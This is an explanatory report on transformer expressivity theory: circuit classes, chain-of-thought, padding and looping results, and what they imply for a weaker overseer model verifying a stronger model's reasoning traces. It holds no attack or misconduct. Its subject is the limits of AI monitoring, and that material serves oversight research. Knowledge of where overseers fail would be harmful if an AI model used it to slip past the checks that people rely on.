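# What transformer expressivity theory implies for weak models checking stronger models' reasoning

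## What does it mean for a weaker model to check a stronger model's reasoning?

In transformer expressivity theory, researchers prove what a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, can and cannot compute, whatever parameter values it learns in training. The results bear on a plan in AI safety. When a model's work exceeds what people can review by hand, its developers can have a weaker but more trusted model, the overseer, judge the stronger model's written reasoning. The plan is attractive mainly where judging takes less computation than reasoning. Checking a completed sudoku takes less work than solving it, but checking that a chess move is the best one may take as much analysis as finding the move.

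### Transformers and traces

A transformer turns each token in its input, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines formally. The attention part scores how much the token at each position matters to the token at every other position. For each position, it converts the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from across the text. In models that generate text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward part then applies the same calculation to each position separately. No position's output depends on another position's output from the same layer, so a layer can process the whole text at once. The number of layers stays the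 same however long the text is.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields a single token or, when the model acts as a judge, a single verdict. To write a text, the model appends each new token to its input and runs again. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* traces this design to training, where the text already exists, so the network can predict all its words at once and developers can spread the work over many processors. This advantage disappears in ordinary use because the next word does not exist yet.

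However, the loop also lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than its layers alone allow, because the model can write down intermediate results before it answers and use them as input for later passes. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. For an overseer, this text is a trace, a sequence of steps that leads from a problem to an answer.

### Eight shuffles of five objects

The task is to find the final order of five objects in a row, A to E, after following a list of instructions that rearranges them eight times. A model that writes down the order after each rearrangement produces the following trace.

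| Step | Shuffle | Arrangement written |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the first to the end | A C D E B |
| 3 | Swap the second and fourth | A E D C B |
| 4 | Move the first to the end | E D C B A |
| 5 | Swap the first two | D E C B A |
| 6 | Reverse the last three | D E A B C |
| 7 | Move the first to the end | E A B C D |
| 8 | Swap the first and last | D A B C E |

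To confirm line 5, a checker needs only line 4 and the fifth instruction. If the model had written only the final order, D A B C E, the checker would have to work through the shuffles itself. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways, and any list of shuffles, however long, has the same effect as one of those 120. Mathematicians call the task of finding which one the word problem of the group of shuffles.

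### Verifying, simulating and locating errors

People use "checking" for jobs that demand quite different amounts of work.

Verifying a trace means deciding whether it is valid, with every step following from the problem and the steps before it. For the shuffles, this takes eight small tests that can all run in parallel. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same structure for routes through a network of points and links. A verifier tests each consecutive pair of points in a proposed route for a link, all in parallel, without having to search for a route. Validity is a stricter standard than a correct answer, because an invalid trace can still end in the right arrangement if two errors cancel.

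When the overseer has to simulate or predict the stronger model, it must work out what that model will answer from the problem and at most part of the trace. An overseer might need to do this to forecast what a model will do in a situation that has not yet come up. In the shuffle example, the overseer would have to carry out all eight shuffles itself.

Locating an error means finding the step where a trace went wrong. Suppose the model slips at line 5 and writes D E B C A, then applies the remaining three shuffles correctly to the wrong row, finishing with D A C B E. Every arrangement from line 5 on is wrong, but line 5 is the only faulty step because lines 6 to 8 each follow from the line above. An overseer that compares only final answers can tell that something failed, but not where. *VeryTrace* (2026) uses this weakness to argue for checking step by step. In the formal model of *Verify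 to Amplify* (2026), a verifier runs on every prefix of the trace, starting with the first step, then the first two, and so on. The first prefix that a reliable verifier rejects ends at the error. Locating the error this way takes some extra runs and requires an overseer that can judge prefixes, not only whole traces.

### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists measure how much computation each job needs by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which computes something simple, such as the AND of its inputs, and passes the result on. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that any signal has to pass through, one after another, before it reaches the output. Depth corresponds to the running time when gates work in parallel wherever possible. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem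 takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. A simple procedure must be able to generate the circuit for any given n. Theorists compare circuit families by how their size and depth grow with n.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is much like a circuit of fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta say this is why circuits suit transformers better than the older hierarchy of grammars and automata, which fits machines that read text one symbol at a time. The exact correspondence depends on modelling choices, above all on how many bits each number in the network carries. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) traces seemingly contradictory results in the field to such differences. Under the common assumption of log precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, one forward pass can solve only problems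 in the circuit class TC0.

Seven complexity classes matter here. The first three are defined by limits on polynomial-size circuits, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The other four are defined by limits on an ordinary step-by-step computer.

| Class | What it allows | A familiar problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to an AND or OR | Adding two binary numbers |
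| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Deciding whether a motion won more than half the votes |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, gates with at most two inputs | Finding the total effect of a list of shuffles of five objects |
| L | Memory proportional to log n | Following a treasure hunt in which each clue names the place of the next |
| NL | The same memory, plus guessing: the answer is yes if some series of guesses succeeds | Deciding whether any route through one-way streets joins two addresses |
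| P | Time polynomial in n | Computing the last cell of a spreadsheet of true/false formulas that refer to earlier cells |
| NP | A proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time | Deciding whether three colours are enough for a map on which no neighbours match |

A problem that is usually solved step by step may not need to be. Addition is in the weakest class, although the method taught in school goes from right to left and, as Quanta Magazine points out, takes twice as many steps for 20-digit numbers as for 10-digit ones. In binary, a position receives a carry exactly when some position to its right produces one and every position in between passes it along. A circuit can test all those possibilities in parallel, in constant depth.

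Shuffles seem to be different. The natural shortcut is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, which takes three rounds for eight shuffles and about log n rounds for n. In 1986 David Barrington proved that this word problem is as hard as anything in NC1, so if constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates could solve it, all of NC1 would be inside TC0. His result requires shuffles of at least five objects. For four or fewer, constant depth with counting is enough.

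### What "hard" means when it rests on a conjecture

Each class in the table contains the one above it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP

Theorists have proved that the first inclusion is strict, since the majority function lies in TC0 and no AC0 family computes it. Nobody has proved that any of the other five is strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it remains open even whether TC0 equals P, and if the two are equal, NC1, L and NL are also the same class. Most researchers believe that all the inclusions are strict. The hardness result in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) depends on a gap between constant and logarithmic depth, which the paper calls widely believed but unproven. The paper lists composition in non-solvable groups, such as the group of shuffles of five objects, as one candidate problem for proving the gap.

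Current proof techniques stop working for circuit classes slightly beyond AC0. Exponential lower bounds on size exist for AC0, but as of October 2026 no explicit problem was known to need more than linear size in general circuits of logarithmic depth, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports no explicit lower bound for TC0 beyond a small constant depth.

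AI systems have since settled many neighbouring questions. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from one of OpenAI's internal models, includes a proof that random coin flips add no power to L, but judging by their titles, none of the listed results separates any two of the seven classes. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judges in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. P versus NP was still open on December 3, when Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

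Most hardness claims about transformers are conditional. For example, if TC0 and NC1 differ, then no log-precision transformer can compose arbitrarily long lists of shuffles in a single forward pass. This implication has been proved, but it is still a conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. The support for that conjecture is largely that nobody has found the shallow circuits that would refute it.

Support from an unproven assumption can fail. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. Under the hypothesis, solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that beats every such bound. Researchers had derived many other hardness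 results from the hypothesis, including a lower bound on the time needed to find large groups of mutual friends in a network. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation removes the argument for those results but doesn't show that they are false. A refutation of TC0 ≠ NC1 would make the shuffle claim false, because by Barrington's theorem the circuits that the claim excludes would exist.

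How much one surprise should lower confidence in other conjectures is a matter of judgement. Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then rose to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

### Growing inputs

All these classes describe what happens as inputs get longer, and they don't limit what can be computed at any single length. Eight shuffles of five objects allow 120^8 different lists, about 43 quadrillion, and a constant-depth circuit could store the answer to every one. That table is finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of shuffles, so it fails as a general method. No theorem about TC0 and NC1 therefore implies that a particular model will fail on eight shuffles, or on eighty. Combining shuffles in pairs reduces a thousand of them to one in ten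 rounds, and large models have more than ten layers.

The limits also concern perfect performance on all inputs. A transformer may handle many special cases of a problem that it cannot solve in general, as the machine learning researcher Daniel Hsu told Quanta Magazine. Conversely, proofs that a transformer can solve a problem show that suitable parameters exist, but not whether training would find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature deals with what transformers can express and comparatively little with what they learn.

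### Four ways to be weaker

An overseer can be weaker than the model it judges because it has fewer layers, is narrower, is allowed fewer tokens of reasoning before its verdict, or has less knowledge. Complexity theory covers some of these differences much more fully than others.

Kolaitis and Sengupta treat depth, width and chain length as separate parameters. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the product of the number of attention heads, the length of the vectors and the bits of precision. The standard analysis holds depth constant, so a model with 10 layers and a model with 100 fall under the same TC0 bound. The bound also allows polynomial size, which covers both narrow and wide models. A difference in depth or width can therefore change the complexity class only if it grows with the input length n. Chain length has a much clearer effect, because theorists let the number of written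 tokens depend on n, and different growth rates lead to different classes. The theory is therefore most informative when the overseer must answer at once and the stronger model may reason at length.

The complexity classes do not account for what a model knows. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training* separates two settings for its route-checking task, one where the prompt contains the network of links and one where the model has to remember it from training. The parallel test is equally shallow in both. But in the second setting, an overseer that never learned a link will reject a sound route that uses it, and one that learned a false link will accept a bad route. Extra layers or a longer chain of thought would not reliably fix either mistake, because the missing fact is in neither the prompt nor the model.

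## What can a transformer compute in one forward pass?

An overseer that gives its verdict without reasoning first has only one forward pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves the basic limit on what that pass can compute. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each of its values has O(log n) bits, where n is the number of input tokens, then some family of TC0 circuits computes the same function.

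### Why one pass fits into a constant-depth circuit

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. Most of these replacements work because a function of c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can store the whole function as a lookup table. The circuit needs NOT gates on the input bits, one AND gate for each possible input, and one OR gate for each output bit, so its depth is three and its size is polynomial in n. For a thousand tokens, log n is about 10, so the table for a function of 20 bits has about a million entries, the square of the number of tokens.

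Adding n numbers is the only operation too large for a lookup table, but TC0 circuits can do it in some constant depth a.

| Part of the transformer | What the circuit does | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Looks up a vector for each token and position | 3 |
| Attention scores | Looks up a score for every pair of positions, all in parallel | 3 |
| Softmax total | Adds the n scores for each position | a |
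| Weighted values | Looks up each vector multiplied by its share of the total | 3 |
| Attention output | Adds the n weighted vectors | a |
| Feed-forward map | Looks up the new vector for each position | 3 |

The circuit computes the embedding once and the other five rows once per layer, so its total depth is 3 + (9 + 2a)d. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so a longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

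A table can hold any function of the right size, so the theorem applies to every setting of the weights, regardless of the training method. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

One forward pass can check that the brackets match in a Boolean formula such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), but it cannot work out whether the formula is true for all such formulas unless TC0 = NC1. This is because evaluating formulas is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and as hard as any problem there. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024), which gives this example, also shows that softmax transformers stay in TC0 even when the number of bits of precision grows polynomially with n. With average-hard attention, where a position averages over whichever positions have the top score, the bound holds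 for exact arithmetic too, provided the model has no layer normalisation (a rescaling step). Each layer can lengthen the numbers by a factor of about n, so after a fixed number of layers they still have only polynomially many bits, and TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of that length.

### How assumptions about attention and precision move the bound

In the table above, only the two additions use majority gates. If a model's attention does not need real addition, the bound drops to AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main cases, and the last row comes from Chiang's results.

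| Attention | Bits per number | One pass lies in |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard: each position copies from one top-scoring position | Any number (exact fractions) | AC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | Constant | AC0 |
| Softmax or average-hard | Proportional to log n | TC0 |
| Softmax | Polynomial in n | TC0 |

Copying from a single position involves no sum. With constant precision, the model still adds, but once the running total is large enough, adding another small term rounds back to the same total. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that once a value has occurred a certain number of times, further occurrences don't change such a sum. The models it studies, which have no information about word positions, can determine whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's.

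TC0 is a reasonable default bound for real models, even though they use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32, which strictly would put them in AC0. For a context of 256,000 tokens, log n is about 18, so at the lengths people use, 16 or 32 bits is roughly what log precision would allow.

### What one pass can do

We can't tell from an upper bound how much of TC0 a transformer can compute. To find out, theorists study which languages a transformer recognises. A language is a set of strings, and a transformer recognises it if it accepts exactly the strings in that set.

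Kolaitis and Sengupta report that text-generating transformers with unique hard attention and no positional information recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages built from single letters using union, concatenation and complement (all strings except those in a given language), without the star operation, which allows unlimited repetition. The language made up of the empty string, ab, abab, ababab and so on is star-free despite its repetition, because complement can define it as the strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain the same letter twice in a row. The language of strings with an even number of a's is not star-free.

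Softmax attention can also count. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, formalize this with a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program is a list of operations, each of which produces either a true/false value or a whole number at every position in the text. A true/false operation can test whether the token at that position is a given letter, test whether one count is at most another, or combine earlier true/false values with AND and NOT. A whole-number operation can count the positions up to this one where an earlier true/false value is true, or take the sum, difference, minimum or maximum of earlier counts. The program accepts the text if its last operation is true at the last position.

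Their program for matching brackets runs as follows on the string ) (.

| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| More closing than opening? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals agree at the end, but there has been one violation, so the program rejects the string.

A transformer can run a C-RASP program by using attention to count and the feed-forward part to compare two counts. Attention that weights all earlier positions equally computes an average, and the average of a true/false value is the number of positions where it is true divided by the total number of positions. Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program translates into a softmax transformer that works at every input length.

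*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) turned this into an exact match for transformers that round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. If they also round inside attention, only a weaker fragment called C-RASP+ remains, according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026). But for texts up to any chosen length, one can translate a C-RASP program into C-RASP+ with only a polynomial increase in size, so the difference matters mainly for claims about unlimited lengths.

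The match also holds layer by layer, with the number of layers equal to how deeply counts are nested inside other counts. Yang and colleagues used this to prove that each additional layer adds power, which the TC0 bound cannot show. Each of their test languages consists of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. For example, aabbba has three blocks. A transformer of this kind with k layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, and when they trained transformers on these languages, the results were close to the prediction.

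An overseer with fewer layers than the model it judges can therefore be weaker in one pass, even though both are in TC0. Extra width is a poor substitute for the missing layers. Yang and colleagues cite a result by Chen and co-authors on applying k + 1 functions one after another. A transformer with k + 1 layers can do this with modest width, but one with k layers needs width that grows polynomially with the input length.

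### Filler tokens and repeated layers

C-RASP cannot express everything in TC0. Attention compares pairs of positions, so one layer makes roughly n² comparisons in parallel on an input of length n, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ or even n^10 gates. Padding makes up the difference by appending blank tokens to the input, whose positions the model uses as workspace.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that transformers with polynomially many blanks recognise exactly TC0. The proof starts from a known equivalence between TC0 and a logic whose formulas can refer to positions in the text and state that something holds for most pairs of positions. In a text of n tokens, a formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments of positions to variables, and the construction gives each assignment its own blank token. A two-variable formula over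 a text of 100 tokens needs 10,000 blanks. Each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all assignments in parallel.

That proof used average-hard attention. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) extends the equivalence to softmax attention. With softmax, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision, and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision or above. Once each vector has enough bits to tell the n positions apart, making the vectors longer does not let the transformer solve more problems. A one-pass overseer can therefore use blank tokens to run more tests in parallel, but they will not help with work that must happen in sequence.

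Sequential work needs depth, and a looped transformer gains depth by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The number of repeats can grow with the input length n. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log n repeats suffice for two problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve under the standard conjectures. The first is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, and the second is recognising any regular language, which amounts to tracking a system with finitely many states through a list of changes. The shuffle problem is an example of the second, and the method resembles the pairing trick from the previous section.

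An ordinary model with a fixed number of layers gets the same benefit on inputs up to a certain length, which Merrill and Sabharwal calculated for their construction.

| Layers | Longest string, for any regular language | Largest network, for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 107 tokens | 128 points |
| 80 | about 440,000 tokens | about 2.1 billion points |

These figures amount to four more layers each time the string doubles in length and two more each time the network doubles in size. They show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Achieving the same effect by adding width instead would require the width to grow faster than any polynomial, again assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

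Connectivity probably can't be solved with fewer than log n layers. The evidence comes from a model of computing in which many machines with limited memory exchange messages in rounds. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) notes that, for networks with few links, all known methods in that model seem to need about log n rounds, and that researchers now base other lower bounds on the conjecture that no faster method exists.

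A log-precision transformer can also use padding and looping together. With polynomially many blank tokens and about (log n)^k repeats, it recognises exactly the problems that threshold circuits of that depth can solve. Taken over all k, these problems make up the class NC, which contains every problem that parallelises well. Such transformers still could not solve problems in P but outside NC, if there are any.

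### Why shuffling five objects is so hard

The best-known hardness result for one-pass transformers comes from Barrington's theorem, which the previous section used without proof. The theorem relies on the fact that logical formulas can be evaluated by composing permutations.

Two well-chosen shuffles, x and y, can compute the AND of two statements. The sequence is x, then y, then undo x, then undo y, where x and its undoing are included only if the first statement is true, and y and its undoing only if the second is true. If either statement is false, any remaining steps cancel and the row ends as it began. If both are true, the row ends up changed. Adding a fixed shuffle at the end swaps the changed and unchanged outcomes, which gives NOT.

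Building large formulas requires using the output of one AND as the input of the next. This works with five objects because one can choose x and y so that each moves all five objects round in a single cycle and their combined effect is also a cycle of all five. It fails with four or fewer objects because, after three levels of nesting, every choice of shuffles leaves the objects unchanged. Mathematicians call groups with this property solvable.

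Each AND uses both of its inputs twice, so each level of the formula makes the list of shuffles at most four times as long. A circuit of depth log n becomes a list of about 4^(log n) = n² shuffles, each of which depends on a single input bit. A constant-depth circuit can easily write out that list, so a TC0 circuit for the word problem would solve every problem in NC1.

The same holds for every finite group that is not solvable, as Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. S5 is the group of all 120 shuffles of five objects, and A5 is the half of those shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. Huang and colleagues treat these word problems as the basic form of state tracking, which is working out how things stand after a series of changes, such as when following a chess game from its moves or running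 a program by hand.

At log precision, the resulting limit on one-pass transformers depends on the conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1. At constant precision, the limit holds without any conjecture, even for tracking just two objects. Two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of swaps is odd, so tracking them means solving the parity problem, which complexity theorists have proved lies outside AC0.

### From the worst case to the average case

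Solving the word problem, in the sense used so far, means getting every list right. A method that got one list in a trillion wrong would not meet that standard, but it would still make an excellent overseer. So to judge a shallow method as an overseer, we need to know how often it must fail.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the measure that this calls for. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that a shallow circuit can reach on it:

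ceiling(n) = the highest value of Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)]

Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and C is a circuit with TC0 gates that may use random bits r. The circuit has depth at most D and at most n^s gates, for constants D and s fixed in advance. Without these limits the definition would be trivial, because a large enough circuit could store all the answers for any single length. Calling a ceiling low means that, for every choice of D and s, it is low once n is large enough.

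The ceiling also applies to any procedure that runs a transformer a fixed number of times, because chaining a fixed number of constant-depth circuits produces another constant-depth circuit. He et al. derive three theorems about chains of thought from this fact.

Tasks can be graded by the highest accuracy that any family of shallow circuits can reach on them. A task is inherently serial if no such family gets every input right. It is average-case serial if every such family fails on at least a fixed share of inputs. It is maximally serial if no such family beats guessing by more than an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every k. Word problems include examples of all three, assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

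| Long lists of | Accuracy of guessing | Ceiling | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers to add modulo 60 | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A5 shuffles, nearly all lists having at most three that move anything | Varies | Close to 1 | Inherently serial only |
| Random S5 shuffles | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| Random A5 shuffles | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

In the second row, a circuit can pick out the few shuffles that matter and look up their combined effect. This fails on lists with too many such shuffles, but those lists hardly ever occur. In the third row, a circuit can use a partial shortcut. It can count the shuffles that take an odd number of swaps to determine whether the combined shuffle is odd or even. This rules out half of the 120 candidates and doubles the chance of a correct guess. The shortcut doesn't help with A5, which contains only even shuffles.

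The A5 result goes back to Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, who proved in 2013 that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, shallow circuits have at most a tiny advantage in telling a random list of A5 shuffles from a random list with a prescribed total effect. He et al. use this to show that prediction accuracy is at most 1/60 + 1/n^k, for every constant k and all large enough n.

If a few lists are hard, nearly all are, because any list can be disguised as a random one. To disguise a list of shuffles g1 to gn, one draws random shuffles h0 to hn and replaces each gi with "undo h(i−1), then gi, then hi". Neighbouring h's cancel, so the disguised list has the total effect "undo h0, then the true total, then hn", from which the true total is easy to recover. The disguised list is uniformly random, whatever the original was.

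Suppose a shallow circuit did noticeably better than one in 60 on random lists. We could run it in parallel on many disguises of the same list and tally the recovered answers. The right answer might not be the most common one, so He et al. compare the tally with the circuit's known pattern of errors and prove that in A5 only the right answer fits. All of this takes constant depth, so the result would be a shallow circuit that solves every list, which the conjecture rules out.

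A matching result at constant precision does not depend on a conjecture. AC0 circuits can predict the parity of n random bits with probability at most one half plus an amount that shrinks almost exponentially in n.

The A5 bound requires a slightly stronger assumption than the usual conjecture. The circuits in the argument may store a different table for each input length, so the conjecture has to hold even for circuit families that no single procedure generates. He et al. also assume that every family fails at all sufficiently large input lengths. If families fail only at infinitely many lengths, the bound holds only at infinitely many lengths.

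In September 2026, He and colleagues still listed TC0 ≠ NC1 as an open problem. If the two classes were equal, the ceiling for A5 would be 1 instead of 1/60.

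## What does writing out a chain of thought add?

Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer that must answer in one forward pass can hardly beat guessing on long random lists of A5 shuffles. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can get every list right if it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle.

### Why feeding tokens back adds serial steps

During a forward pass, results only move from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but layer 1 never receives anything that layer 10 computed. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the model picks the token using the top layer's output and then feeds it back in at the bottom layer. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run about 32,000 layers in sequence, although whatever it computes between one token and the next still has to fit into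 one pass. Each token also passes on little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, described writing out a chain of thought as increasing a transformer's effective depth, and analysed the effect for school mathematics. To evaluate 3 × (1 + 2) − 4, their chain carries out one operation at a time and copies the rest, giving 3 × 3 − 4, then 9 − 4, then 5. A transformer with five layers of five attention heads each can write such chains for expressions of any length, provided the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime, which keeps the numbers small. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without a chain would need a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression. The same contrast holds for systems of linear equations, where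 the chain eliminates one variable at a time.

### The shuffle chain, token by token

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can recognise any regular language by writing n + 1 tokens for an input of length n. For the eight shuffles from the start of this report, it would write nine tokens, one for the arrangement after each shuffle and one for the verdict, such as whether the objects are back in their starting order. There are 120 possible arrangements, so each arrangement token carries about seven bits.

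When the model writes the fifth token, D E C B A, its input at the current position is the arrangement it has just written, E D C B A. One attention head counts the arrangements already in the chain, and another uses that count to fetch the fifth shuffle from the input. The feed-forward part then looks up the result in a table with an entry for every pair of arrangement and shuffle, 120 × 120 = 14,400 in all. The table's size doesn't depend on the number of shuffles in the input.

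Real models have no single token for D E C B A. Writing the eight arrangements letter by letter takes 40 tokens, so the chain is five times as long, but its length still grows in proportion to the length of the list.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on this task in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Even shallow models learned it with a chain, but without one, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate for guessing a number between 1 and 5. A chain also gives a model more training signal, so as a control they trained models to predict every intermediate arrangement without getting their predictions back as input. These models did not solve the task well, which suggests that the benefit comes from feeding the tokens back.

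### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a step-by-step computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that is on one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine, by a fixed table of rules, the new state, the symbol to write and the direction the head moves.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, the transformer writes one token per step, and the token records those three things. Suppose a machine has to replace ab with cb, and its tape holds aab.

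| Step | Cell under the head | Symbol read | Token: new state, symbol written, move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | "seen an a", a, right |
| 2 | 2 | a | "seen an a", a, right |
| 3 | 3 | b | "go back", b, left |
| 4 | 2 | a | "halt", c, stay |

The tape now holds a c b, but no token contains the whole tape. The chain is a list of changes, and the model has to reconstruct the one cell it needs at each step. For step 4, it adds up the moves so far (right, right, left), which puts the head on cell 2. It then searches the chain for the latest step at which the head was on cell 2. That was step 2, which wrote an a, so the cell still holds an a. If the head had never been there, the model would take the symbol from the input, or a blank if the cell is past the end of the input. The feed-forward part then applies the rule for "go back" and a.

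The search is the difficult part, because attention computes averages, not totals. A head position of 3 comes out as 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/40 at the fortieth, so the two don't match. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a "layer-norm hash". The tenth token can also compute 1/10, and the fortieth 1/40, so the model forms the vectors (3/10, 1/10, −3/10, −1/10) and (3/40, 1/40, −3/40, −1/40). Layer normalisation rescales both to length one, which makes them identical. The inner product of two rescaled vectors is 1 exactly when the head positions are equal, so attention can find the matching steps. An extra term in the score favours the most recent one.

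A machine that runs for t steps therefore needs a chain of t tokens, plus the tokens of its output. The proof assumes log precision, average-hard attention and two small changes to the usual architecture. Attention at each position excludes the position itself, and layer normalisation can act on a chosen part of the vector.

### What each chain length can do

The simulation gives a lower bound on the power of a chain, and comparing transformers with ordinary computers gives an upper bound. Together, the two bounds produce a hierarchy for log-precision transformers.

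| Tokens in the chain, for input length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language and everything a Turing machine can do in n steps, but nothing that needs more than about n bits of memory |
| About n² | Also whether a route through one-way streets joins two points |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

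Merrill and Sabharwal could only show that problems solvable with chains of about log n tokens are in L, the class for logarithmic memory. Li, Liu and colleagues tightened this bound to TC0 by counting transcripts. With a two-token vocabulary, a chain of log n tokens has only 2^(log n) = n transcripts, so a circuit can try them all in parallel. For each transcript, the circuit checks every token by running the transformer on the input and the preceding tokens to see whether it outputs that token. These checks can also run in parallel, because the transcript already contains the earlier tokens. Exactly one transcript passes all its checks, and the circuit outputs its answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about n^15.6 transcripts, which is impractical but still polynomial.

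The argument fails for longer chains. A chain of (log n)² binary tokens has n^(log n) possible transcripts, which grows faster than any polynomial. The argument also fails for looped transformers, which can recognize every regular language by repeating their layers about log n times. Each repeat adds as much depth as a written token does, but it passes on a full vector at every position rather than a single token, so there are far too many possible intermediate states to enumerate.

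Transformers that write polynomially long chains can solve exactly the problems in P. An ordinary computer can run a transformer for polynomially many tokens in polynomial time, since each new token only has to be compared with the ones before it. Conversely, every problem in P can be solved by a Turing machine in polynomially many steps, and a chain can record those steps one by one. This result was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. However, polynomial length is a generous standard for feasibility, because the polynomial may be n^10.

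### Constant precision and circuits

If a model stores each number in a constant number of bits, the hierarchy starts lower, and a model that writes up to about log n tokens can solve only problems in AC0. Li, Liu and colleagues proved that such a model can still evaluate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, if its width grows with log n.

The chain lists the value of each gate in order. Suppose a circuit has inputs x1 and x2, where gate 3 is NOT x1 and gate 4 is x2 AND gate 3. For x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the chain is 1, 1. The encoding of each position in the text contains the next gate's type and the labels of its inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, the feed-forward part computes the gate's value from them, and the model writes the result. Each result is available to the lowest layer on the next pass, so a model with a fixed number of layers can evaluate a circuit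 of any depth.

The position encodings describe the circuit, so each input length can have its own unrelated circuit. With chains of polynomial length, transformers can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits, a class that contains P. Parity is in that class but outside AC0, so at constant precision the gain from writing out a chain of thought is proven without assuming TC0 ≠ NC1.

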